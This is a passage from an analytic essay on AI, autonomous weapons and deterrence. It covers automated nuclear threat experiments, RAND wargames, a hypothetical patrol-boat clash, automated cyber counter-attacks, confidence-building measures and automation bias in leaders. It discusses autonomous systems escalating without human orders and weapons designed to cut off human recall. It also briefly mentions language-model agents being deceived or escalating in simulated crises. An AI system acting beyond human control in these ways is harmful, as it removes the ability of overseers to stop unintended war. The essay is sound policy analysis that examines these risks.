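Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat is more persuasive when it is automated. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read that President Putin had publicly warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read that he had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Putin kept control of the launch in the ordinary version of this threat, while in the automated version an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

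Making the threat explicit had a clear effect even without automation. In the first study, the share of the public who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of Parliament, October 2024 (117) |
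|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference: 39.1% against 38.5% |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Slightly higher, but possibly by chance | Higher: support about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a nuclear accident | About 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference: 28.2% against 26.3% |

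Oddly, the MPs did not think an automated launch was any more likely, yet they were less willing to risk one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down when facing an unprecedented machine. The first explanation is close to Schelling's cliff edge, where fear of losing control makes an opponent back down. But the average difference was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, in a sample of 117, which is too little evidence to base nuclear policy on.

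The wording also mattered. In the first study, participants in the automated group read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second study because a real system might well have an override. The effect on public support for crossing the line was then too uncertain to draw a conclusion from.

Participants in all three studies were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and that the automated system was switched on. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of automation, but it assumes away the hardest part of making such a threat, which is getting the other side to believe it. The experiments therefore show how people react to an automated threat they already believe, and a real government might never convince its adversary.

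If automating threats does work, it also works for aggressors, as in this scenario, where Putin used the threat to keep what he had just conquered. Explicit threats also made the public more hostile to Russia, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, but automating the threat did not add significantly to any part of this backlash.

### RAND's crisis between thinking machines

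Most deterrence is conventional, and most of the machines involved will be ships, aircraft and planning software. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND reported on a wargame set in a future East Asia. China dominated the region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems.

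An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves in the wargame. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. Japan and the United States responded with exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and switched their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous mode. China only watched at first, then followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.

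In the wargame, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. Wong recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that it "was a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleets in force, the fleets withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory.

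RAND derived a set of pairings from the game, each matching those who make the decisions with those who are physically present. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the first two pairings in the table, and Johnson describes the last.

| Decisions | Presence | Risk of escalation | Cost of a miscalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly human (the allies in the game) | Mostly machines | Lower | Lower |
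| Mostly machine (China in the game) | Mostly human | Very high | Higher |
| Mostly machine | Mostly machines | Higher | Lower |

The reasoning is plausible. People making the decisions have time to look for a way out, and the loss of a machine provokes less anger. But China also began the game with more aggressive aims, so one cannot tell how much of the escalation its machines caused. The allies' arrangement was safer, but it let China decide when the crisis would get worse.

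RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence relies, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. Many later writers repeat this point, but RAND inferred it rather than measuring it in the game. In the game itself, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, a rise in the level of conflict that no political leader intended.

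CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes later crisis games, run in early 2023 with a randomised design and players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI, so it could compare groups, which a single game does not allow. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on another exercise, in which American and Chinese forces met in the South China Sea with large numbers of uncrewed vessels and aircraft. It notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link works. This weakens RAND's case for its safest pairing, because a human who sees a crisis through a drone's camera may miss a conciliatory gesture too.

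The biggest change since 2020 is that language models can now read a diplomatic note and explain that it offers a way out, which the software in RAND's scenario supposedly could not do. This does not mean they would give good advice in a crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis with AI players and concluded that nobody yet knows what drives such systems to escalate. Drones usually carry much simpler software, which may be able to recognise a radar but not an apology.

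### Machines cannot die heroically

A small American force in South Korea could not stop a mass invasion alone. Schelling explained the value of such troops: "bluntly, they can die". An American president could hardly ignore their deaths, so an invader must expect a war with the United States. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines Congress replacing these soldiers with robotic sentries that fight just as well. South Korea might still feel abandoned, and might build up its own forces or even seek nuclear weapons.

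Sending robots is a weaker signal of resolve than sending soldiers. Suppose an opponent thinks a government is equally likely to be serious or bluffing. A serious government would send soldiers nine times in ten, and a bluffing one only three times in ten, because it does not want to lose them. If soldiers arrive, the opponent should raise its estimate that the government is serious from 50 to 75 per cent (0.45 / 0.60). Robots are easier to send, so a bluffing government might send them eight times in ten, while a serious one would still send them nine times in ten. Their arrival would then raise the estimate only to 53 per cent (0.45 / 0.85).

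The evidence is mixed. RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may deter better, but also that allies may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a reduced commitment. However, a threat is more believable if the state making it would lose little by carrying it out, and Leys accepts that autonomous aircraft could make a president readier to enforce a warning to a dictator who is attacking refugees. Using robots may therefore be weaker evidence of how much a government cares, while making it more likely that a government that cares only a little will act.

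Leys considers a way to restore credibility in Korea. The United States could program its sentries to strike North Korean targets once enough troops had crossed the border, and to cut off contact with American commanders at that moment so that nobody could call them off. This resembles throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken and has the same defect, since a glitch or a large military exercise might set off the war the sentries were meant to prevent.

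Deterrence also needs assurances, because an opponent has little reason to hold back if the attack will come anyway. In another of Leys's scenarios, American autonomous submersibles have orders to sink Chinese warships, and the fighting then destroys the satellites that carry their communications. Two weeks later the two governments agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that is still out of contact sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans are sincere in promising to stop, but they admit that they cannot recall the other submersibles. Their promise therefore gives China no assurance, and China breaks off the talks.

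Doubt about whether anyone ordered an attack can occasionally help prevent a war. If a Russian air-defence system shot down a Turkish jet and Moscow blamed a malfunction, other governments could accept that explanation, whether or not it was true. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes. But a government that accepts this excuse too readily invites others to use it for attacks they ordered.

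### Johnson's case for a new theory

Johnson goes much further than Leys, arguing that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. In his account, deterrence requires rational actors on both sides, a belief that the defender can and will respond, a threat that the other side understands, and reassurance that compliance will bring safety. He thinks AI undermines all of these. A program that pursues tactical advantage may classify a display of resolve as the start of an attack, or fail to respond to an attempt to calm the situation. It may also send messages that its commanders never intended. Each side would have to understand the other's leaders, the other's machines and its own machines. In a crisis run entirely by machines, Johnson argues, a theory based on human fear and intuition would be "effectively redundant".

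Johnson also worries about weapons that nobody has automated. A state might fire early, or hand more of the launch decision to machines, because it fears that AI will help its rivals find its mobile missile launchers and submarines, even if that fear is mistaken.

Johnson's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. The submarine argument is classical deterrence theory, since a vulnerable second strike is dangerous for the same reasons that strategists gave in the Cold War. Johnson also expects strategic decisions to remain fundamentally human for the foreseeable future, and describes the discussion as largely theoretical and speculative. As long as people decide whether to go to war, a rival can still frighten or reassure them. The assumption that a ship's or an aircraft's behaviour shows what its government intends does need revision, though Jervis's case of the agents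 in Samoa suggests that it was never very safe.

### How states could learn to signal through machines

Governments had to learn human signals too. They know what a naval blockade or a recalled ambassador means because they have seen many of them. Players in RAND's game tried to create a new signal of resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. China's lack of reaction to the autonomous missile defences is not surprising, because no one had agreed what the level of autonomy meant and a rival at sea would struggle to see it.

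Governments could agree beforehand on what some signals mean. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, to give armed forces a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning systems they deploy. Participants might agree, for example, that a patrol drone is backing down if it turns away and switches off its targeting radar, and that the other side's software should then hold fire and alert a person. A state could fake this signal to gain a few seconds, so navies would probably trust it on patrols before they trusted it in missile defence.

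A government that wants to look serious can also put something at risk again. Leys suggests that autonomous weapons could reinforce a tripwire force instead of replacing it, which would keep soldiers' lives at stake and make the force harder to defeat. In the example above, the signal returns to full strength if a bluffing government would again send the force only three times in ten. Scarce and expensive machines, or a public promise to defend them, might achieve part of this effect without soldiers.

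Engineers could make assurances more believable by designing weapons to stop unless someone renews their orders. If Leys's submersibles had gone dormant after 72 hours without a fresh code, they would have been harmless long before the ceasefire. But an enemy who learned of the limit could jam communications for three days and sail past, so commanders would want a longer limit than diplomats would. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI far more capable than today's might let countries make binding commitments. That would address Fearon's commitment problem, though they note that it would create opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation.

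All of these methods need time to become familiar, and software may change too quickly for that. Cold War warships stayed in service for decades, so officers on both sides could learn how they behaved. Leys points out that what armed forces learn from an encounter between two autonomous systems may not apply to the next versions of those systems.

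## How autonomous forces can escalate a crisis without orders

Armed forces know least about how two autonomous systems will interact when the systems first meet. If that happens during a crisis, the systems may exchange fire before any officer knows they have detected each other. RAND's wargame ended in inadvertent escalation, but so much happened in it that the machines' role is hard to isolate. A hypothetical encounter between two boats is easier to follow.

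### Forty seconds in a disputed strait

Suppose states A and B both claim a narrow strait and patrol it with armed uncrewed boats. Neither government wants a fight, and each has given its boats rules that its admirals consider cautious. A boat from A then rounds an island and appears 600 metres from a boat from B.

| Time | What happens | Rule that the software follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | B's boat detects A's boat on radar | Track every vessel nearby |
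| 2 seconds | B's boat cannot classify it, because the camera image is blurred | Get a closer look at unknown vessels |
| 4 seconds | B's boat launches a small camera drone | The same |
| 20 seconds | A's boat detects the drone coming straight at it and classifies it as an attack drone | Shoot down attack drones within 300 metres |
| 22 seconds | A's boat shoots the drone down, and some of its bullets land near B's boat | The same |
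| 24 seconds | B's boat fires a missile, which cripples A's boat | Return fire |
| 28 seconds | Two more of A's boats, a few kilometres away, fire missiles at B's boat | Defend any boat under attack |
| 40 seconds | The missiles sink B's boat | |

Both boats send an alert to shore when the gun fires. On each side, a duty officer must read it, watch the video, ask other units what they saw and call a superior, which takes about five minutes. Machines that react every 2 seconds can make 150 moves in that time. By the time the officers are ready to give an order, the shooting has been over for more than four and a half minutes.

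The figure of 150 is an upper limit, because the camera drone spent 18 seconds in the air and the last missiles spent 12, and software cannot shorten those flight times. Only about six decisions mattered. The outcome depended less on the number of moves than on how soon one of the machines took an irreversible action.

No known interstate war began this way. The Forge, an Australian defence website, calls a clash that began on 10 February 2018 "uncontrolled escalation". An armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel, and Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus until Russia intervened. The drone flight started the clash, but Israel's leaders decided to retaliate, and there is no sign that machines escalated it on their own.

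The lack of such a war is only mildly reassuring, since rival autonomous boats have had few chances to meet in a crisis. Even after 100 tense encounters without a war, the risk could still be 3 per cent per encounter. At that risk, all 100 would pass without a war about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Mistakes in classification

A's boat mistook a camera drone for an attack drone. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine a similar error between two swarms deployed close together in a political crisis. The software has to react to signs of attack within a split second, so it might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and strike back.

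Even with a low error rate, a large fleet can make frequent mistakes. Suppose each boat misclassifies one encounter in 10,000. A fleet of 200 boats with ten encounters each a day has 2,000 encounters daily, so it makes a mistake every five days on average. Nearly all of these will be harmless, such as mistaking a trawler for a ferry. The dangerous mistakes are those that classify something innocent as an attack. They become more common in a crisis, because more boats are out and commanders have made the software more sensitive to threats.

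In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. The case is good evidence that trained crews will accept a machine's misidentification when they have little time, and that having a person formally in charge may not help. It is poor evidence about escalation, however, because the victims were on the same side and the British government did not think the United States had decided to attack Britain.

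### Rules that are safe only on their own

It is sensible to send up a camera drone to identify a fishing boat, and to shoot in self-defense at a small drone on a collision course. The two rules are dangerous only in combination. A could test its boats for years without discovering the danger, because the test would require B's software. Altmann and Sauer conclude that nobody can test or train for such encounters beforehand.

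In April 2011, a biology textbook was on sale on Amazon for $23.7 million. Two sellers were using pricing programs. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times the first's, to be slightly cheaper. Neither program malfunctioned, but each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, so a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds.

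In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes, and most recovered almost as fast. High-speed trading programs played an essential part. An automatic safeguard paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices steadied when it resumed. Altmann and Sauer compare the crash to the risk from fast weapons, but note that a stock exchange has an authority that can impose a pause on everybody, while states live under anarchy and have no such authority. The sea is more dangerous still because nobody can undo a missile strike, whereas the exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades afterwards. However, boats need time to travel, which slows them down in a way that trading programs were not.

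The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for accidents like these long before high-speed trading. In *Normal Accidents*, he argued that serious failures are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee and are so tightly coupled that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. The opposing forces in the strait form such a system. Perrow's typical case was something like a nuclear power station, which has a single owner who can study the whole of it, whereas the system in the strait has two owners who hide their designs from each other. His theory also gives no rate of failure, so a serious failure could come next month or in two hundred years.

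Adding safeguards does not always help. In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan used the records of American nuclear forces to document a series of near misses, some of them caused by the safety devices themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, because of faulty wiring, the alarm instead triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

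That story supports both sides of the argument about machines. An automatic alarm passed on a mistake faster than anyone could check it, but the mistake went no further because pilots take minutes to get into the air and a man in a car could catch them in time.

### Deception and the fear of being too slow

An opponent can also cause the mistake on purpose. B might broadcast false navigation signals, so that A's boat miscalculates its position as inside A's own waters, or fit a cheap decoy with the radio signature of a warship. A third party that wanted A and B to fight could do the same. Testing gives little protection against this, because an error rate of one in 10,000 measures how often the software fails by chance, and an enemy that finds a situation in which it fails can recreate that situation every time.

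Language models have brought new forms of this weakness. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which defenders recognised that their attacker was an AI agent and altered the computer's replies to make the agent fail. The paper is about defence, but someone could use the same method to provoke an agent.

The fear of being too slow can also cause escalation, even if every sensor is accurate. Suppose each side has 100 boats in the strait. A side that strikes first will lose 20 of them, and a side that waits and is then attacked will lose 80. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to strike, a side that waits loses 80 × *p* boats on average. Striking first is better once *p* exceeds 20 / 80, or 25 per cent. If slower weapons reduced the losses of the side hit first to 40 boats, this threshold would rise to 50 per cent. In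 this example, faster weapons therefore halve the chance of attack at which striking first becomes the better choice, and each side knows that this is true of the other.

This calculation includes only boats, but a political leader would also consider the war that follows. If the war is as bad as losing another 200 boats, the expected loss is equivalent to 220 boats for striking first and 280 × *p* for waiting, so the leader should hold back until *p* reaches 79 per cent. Software whose only goal is to preserve the fleet would fire at 25 per cent. This gap is a good reason to worry about delegating the decision, even to software that works perfectly.

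Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" addresses this kind of problem. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, it examines autonomous weapons' greater operational speed and the reduced human control over battlefield decisions. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warned that a country fighting at machine speed may win sooner but also lose sooner. A government that fears a very quick defeat has a reason to act early, or to loosen the rules on its autonomous weapons before a crisis starts.

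Horowitz notes in his 2026 article, however, that software able to detect a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. Faster sensing and faster shooting thus have opposite effects on a crisis. A navy could buy one without the other, but it is less certain that it would. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, as saying in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he also foresaw a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and admitted that his department had not worked out how to respond.

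### When the fighting touches nuclear forces

Towards the end of the Cold War, the political scientist Barry Posen described how a conventional war could become nuclear without any malfunction. NATO's navies would hunt Soviet attack submarines in northern waters. They might also sink some of the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles, either by mistake or because both kinds operated in the same area. Moscow would see its ability to retaliate shrinking and could not be sure that this was unintended. Western leaders would have approved the naval campaign and left the details to admirals, without ordering an attack on Soviet nuclear forces.

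This argument fits autonomous weapons well because they add another layer below the commander that carries out general orders literally. An underwater drone sent to sink submarines may be unable to tell which ones carry nuclear missiles. Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms could damage antennas, sensors and other exposed parts of a nuclear force. They accept that an attacker might have little confidence that it could disarm its enemy this way, but think the mere possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous.

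Posen's argument applies only when a large conventional war is already under way, so it does little to explain how a skirmish between two patrol boats would escalate to nuclear war. It is more useful as a warning about what should never be on a target list.

### Accident or attack?

The morning after losing a boat in the clash in the strait, B's government must decide whether A meant it to happen. The answer depends on how common accidents are.

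Suppose B thinks that there is a 10 per cent chance that A is hostile. A hostile state would attack in a dispute like this 60 per cent of the time. A peaceful state would never attack on purpose, but its boats might do so by accident. If that happens 2 per cent of the time, the chance that an incident points to a hostile state is

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.078 = 77 per cent

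If accidents happen 10 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.06 / 0.15 = 40 per cent. In 1,000 such disputes, for example, 100 would be with hostile states.

| In 1,000 disputes | Accidents 2% of the time | Accidents 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks | 60 | 60 |
| Accidents | 18 | 90 |
| Chance that an incident was deliberate | 77% | 40% |

If B retaliates whenever an incident is more likely deliberate than accidental, it retaliates after every incident in the middle column, including 18 accidents. In the right-hand column, where the machines are unreliable, it never retaliates, so 90 accidents do not escalate but 60 deliberate attacks go unpunished. Leys's suggestion that other governments could accept a malfunction as an excuse is therefore sound, as is his worry that the excuse could be abused.

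The excuse that an attack was an accident becomes less believable if states exploit it. Once hostile states realise that they can attack without being punished, more of them will do so. If they attack 95 per cent of the time instead of 60, an incident means a 51 per cent chance that the other state is hostile, and B starts retaliating again. Repeated incidents also weaken the excuse. If one incident raises B's estimate of that chance from 10 to 40 per cent, a second raises it to 80, provided that accidents are independent.

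Software accidents are often not independent. All of A's boats run the same program, so a fault that caused one accident is likely to cause another. If the chance of a repeat is 50 per cent, the second incident should raise B's suspicion only from 40 to 44 per cent. But several attacks on the same morning look like a coordinated operation, and Jervis found that leaders tend to see other states as more coordinated than they are. B's government could therefore become very certain of A's hostility on weak evidence.

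Prior beliefs matter even more than accident rates. If the accident rate is 2 per cent, a government that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other state is hostile will raise its estimate to 3 per cent after an incident. This is roughly why Britain could treat the Patriot shootdown as a tragedy. A government that initially sees a 50 per cent chance of hostility will raise its estimate to 97 per cent after the same incident.

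On 3 July 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The United States called it an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The case is much better evidence that an enemy may not believe an honest explanation than it is for The Forge's claim that machine errors lead to escalation. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's automated combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The war did not grow either, and Iran accepted a ceasefire about two weeks later.

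Horowitz notes that an honest explanation is even harder to prove when software is involved. Altmann and Sauer propose a "glass box" for every weapon, a secure record of its sensor data and its communications with its operators. They want it for checking compliance with a treaty, but it could also help A show B that nobody had ordered the attack. A government could still send its boats out with hair-trigger settings, hoping for an incident that it could truthfully say it had not ordered. Even if B believed this, the government might still be responsible for the result.

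### Automated self-defence and cyber counter-attacks

The boats in the strait were all defending themselves or one another, and their programmers would not have called anything they did aggression. Existing automatic defences, like the Phalanx, are mostly fixed to a ship or a base and destroy incoming missiles. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) expect machine learning to lead to much broader automated self-defence that could draw on all of a country's armed forces and launch counter-attacks.

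A mistaken counter-attack is more dangerous in a crisis than a mistaken interception. If an autonomous system mistakes a weather balloon for a missile, intercepting it destroys only the balloon, but striking the suspected launcher means bombing another country. Ashley Deeks argues in *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024) that governments may come to see autonomous force as necessary against hypersonic missiles and other very fast attacks, and that this may in effect hand a machine the decision to start a war. A state's own law may not allow its leader to delegate that decision.

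The danger grows if the software is allowed to act before an attack arrives. Some lawyers think a state may use force in the "last feasible window of opportunity" to prevent an attack. A person judges when that moment has come from everything they know about the other side, while a program needs a numerical threshold, such as a 90 per cent estimated chance of attack. If two states, A and B, both run such programs, A's preparations to defend itself raise B's estimate, and B's preparations then raise A's. In this version of the security dilemma, which runs in seconds instead of years, both estimates can reach the threshold even though neither state meant to attack.

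Governments have the most reason to automate their responses to attacks on computer networks, because an intrusion can spread faster than people can react. As far as Deeks and colleagues knew when they wrote, most defences blocked the attacker or disconnected themselves from outside networks. They thought it entirely possible that states would program a "hack-back" to disable the attacking computers. As in the strait, the other side's software may respond in turn.

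This version is worse in several ways. Nothing has to travel through water or air, so the two sides can make more than 150 moves in five minutes. If the attacker routed the intrusion through neutral C and A's software disables a server there, it may set off C's defences and start a dispute with a government that had no part in the original one. A may also be unsure which state attacked it. If A is 70 per cent sure which state the intrusion came from, and would be 77 per cent sure of hostile intent if it had the right state, the chance that this state attacked it deliberately is 0.7 × 0.77, or 54 per cent. Oesch and colleagues expect speed and secrecy to make retaliation on suspicion alone more likely. In their experiments, attacking and defending agents adapted to each other each time the researchers retrained them, so one encounter may be a poor guide to the next.

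In one respect, automated clashes are less dangerous in computer networks than at sea. Engineers can often restore a disabled server within days, usually nobody dies, and both governments can keep the incident quiet, which is harder when a patrol boat sinks. Many hostile cyber operations between states have passed without a military response, which suggests that an automated exchange would not easily become a war. The risk might be greater if the software cut the power to a city or disabled a radar that also warned of nuclear attack.

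Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, list automated responses to cyberattacks and clashes between autonomous vehicles as ways a machine could in effect take a state into war. They report no case in which either has happened, but they consider it inevitable that AI will play a more direct part in decisions to go to war.

### Can the machines hold back?

Programmers can make a weapon wait before it fires. If B's boat had needed human approval to fire its missile, the clash would have ended after 22 seconds, with the loss of a camera drone. Altmann and Sauer report that some supporters of autonomous weapons argue the weapons could delay returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation. A frightened sailor may shoot to save his life, but a navy can accept the loss of an uncrewed boat. An exchange of 150 moves also requires fast machines on both sides, so one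 side can stop it without the other's agreement. Altmann and Sauer limit their own argument to opponents who both have such weapons.

Restraint has military disadvantages, however. If A learns that B's boats will wait five minutes, A can sink them unopposed or gradually crowd them out of the strait. B could accept that risk for a few patrol boats in peacetime, but hardly for boats protecting a crewed frigate, whose sailors would die during the wait. Altmann and Sauer expect militaries seeking an advantage to remove the pauses that allow human checks. Horowitz replies that armed forces want weapons that work and test them strictly, and that leaders dislike limiting their own options. He is writing mainly about nuclear forces, where his reply is strongest. It may be weaker for patrol boats, because a president who would never automate a nuclear launch may pay no attention to a patrol boat's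 settings.

Another reply is that people are no better. The crew of the *Vincennes* had correct data in front of them and still killed 290 people. But Petrov and other officers saw through Cold War false alarms, which had causes as trivial as sunlight on clouds and a training tape fed into the warning system. Petrov had time as well as good judgement. He could reason that a real attack would involve far more missiles than the handful on his screen, and missiles take up to half an hour to cross between continents. In the strait he would have had two seconds to judge a drone. Requiring a human decision that quickly would add little beyond someone to name in the report.

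The Forge argues that errors should be judged by how serious they are and how many go unnoticed because people supervise machines badly, rather than by their number. This is fair, and using the same program on many machines makes the problem worse. Fifty copies of one program will make the same mistake on the same day, which is harder for a rival to dismiss than fifty tired crews making different mistakes on different days.

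### Rules for encounters

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when their warships harassed each other at close quarters. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear of each other and signal what they were doing, and barred them from simulating attacks. The two navies met every year to review complaints. Horowitz wants an equivalent for autonomous systems, but claims only that the original mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

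The agreement is a confidence-building measure, a step that rivals take to make unintended war less likely without giving up weapons. Horowitz lists four common types, and each has a use in the strait. A and B could share information by telling each other where their autonomous boats patrol, and they could let observers watch an exercise. Rules of the road could require camera drones to carry a standard radio beacon and never fly straight at another vessel. A limit on operations could keep the boats a kilometre apart. Either of the last two would probably have prevented the clash, and the beacon would cost a few dollars.

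A and B could also agree that after a first shot all boats will withdraw and hold fire for ten minutes, an idea borrowed from the trading halts used by stock exchanges. No authority could enforce the pause, so each side would have to believe that the other's software contained it. The Forge suggests extending crisis hotlines below the political level, to the military headquarters that run operations. In the strait, this would let two duty officers on shore compare videos before their ministers had heard of the incident.

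Altmann and Sauer consider a broader deal, in which the leading powers would limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons and agree not to target nuclear forces. They doubt that any state with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability. This is a good objection to wartime rules, but a weaker one to a peacetime rule requiring a one-kilometre gap, because states would not have to give up any weapons.

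Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. To agree on safe distances, A has to reveal something about its sensors' range and what makes its boats fire, and B could use this information to deceive the boats. Horowitz also warns that sharing safety methods may help a rival build more reliable, and so more effective, weapons. He thinks an agreement would work best in peacetime, when states have some incentive to report a malfunction. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials returned to talks about AI in May 2026. A beacon for camera drones would be a modest request at those talks, and neither side would have to show the other any code.

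## Leaders who rely on machine advice, and language models in simulated crises

After patrol boats clash, their governments still have hours or days to work out what happened and decide whether to fight. Software may determine what the people making that decision read first. Erskine and Miller treat such decision-support systems separately from automated self-defence because people remain the "final arbiters" of whether to use force.

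### A decision that is human in form

Suppose a prime minister has until evening to respond to a raid across her country's border. Her intelligence agencies received 4,000 reports overnight, and software picked the 20 that she will read. Her staff thought of nine possible responses, but the software ranked six of them too low for her to see. It also estimates a 70 per cent chance of a full attack within a week. She picks one of the three remaining options. She has followed the constitution, but the software may have filtered out a report that would have changed her mind or a response she would have preferred.

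*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) sorts the tasks of decision-support software into describing a situation, predicting what will happen and prescribing what to do. The prime minister's software did all three. Bode warns that the human in the loop may be "ornamental", partly because requiring human approval at the end draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data.

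Human staff have always filtered what leaders see. Kennedy chose from options that his advisers had drawn up, and he relied on the Air Force's estimate of what an air strike could destroy. But his advisers disagreed, and software could remove some of that disagreement. If three advisers each misjudge a crisis 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). If all three rely on the same program, they may be wrong together 20 per cent of the time. A leader who heard the same advice from all three could not tell whether they had reached it independently.

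Software that predicts attacks can also mislead leaders. According to Erskine and Miller, a consultancy called Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested such software. Because attacks are rare, most warnings can be false even when the software is good. If a neighbour attacks in one month out of 200, and the software warns before 90 per cent of attacks but also in 5 per cent of quiet months, then over 2,000 months it will give 9 correct warnings and about 100 false ones. Only 8 per cent of its warnings will be right. A leader who has heard that the software catches 90 per cent of attacks could easily treat a warning as near-certain. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might already be 20 per cent, the same warning should raise it to 82 per cent. Nobody can measure these error rates well, because there are too few wars to test the software on.

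Software can also play the enemy in military exercises. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise in which an ordinary version of ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. Officers who practise this way may come to expect the real Russia to act like the simulated one.

Erskine and Miller worry most about language models, because people mistake the models' fluent answers for careful judgement. They argue that such models cannot seek the truth or reflect on a recommendation. Even if they are wrong, a leader cannot check a forecast of an enemy's intentions before she acts on it, so a persuasive explanation will sway her whether or not sound reasoning produced it.

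### Who trusts the machine too much?

In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answer, some received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said this adviser was. Participants could then change their answer, so the researchers could see which participants deferred to which adviser.

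People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its suggestions. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The difficulty of the task, a person's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also affected how people responded to the advice.

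A minister who has used a chatbot for a year without studying how it works may therefore be more at risk than one who has never used one. This is an extrapolation, since the participants were ordinary adults and their mistakes in identifying aircraft had no lethal consequences. Their task also had a right answer, while a decision about going to war often has none that anyone can check. Stress might make leaders more biased than the participants, since Bode notes that automation bias grows under pressure. High stakes might instead make them wary of algorithms, which can do just as much harm if the machine is right. Admiral Kimmel kept to his routine before Pearl Harbor despite several warnings.

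Software's recommendations affect a leader's decisions even if she follows them only some of the time. If she would threaten nuclear force in 5 per cent of crises on her own, and her software recommends doing so in 20 per cent, then by following it half the time she will make the threat in 12.5 per cent of crises.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

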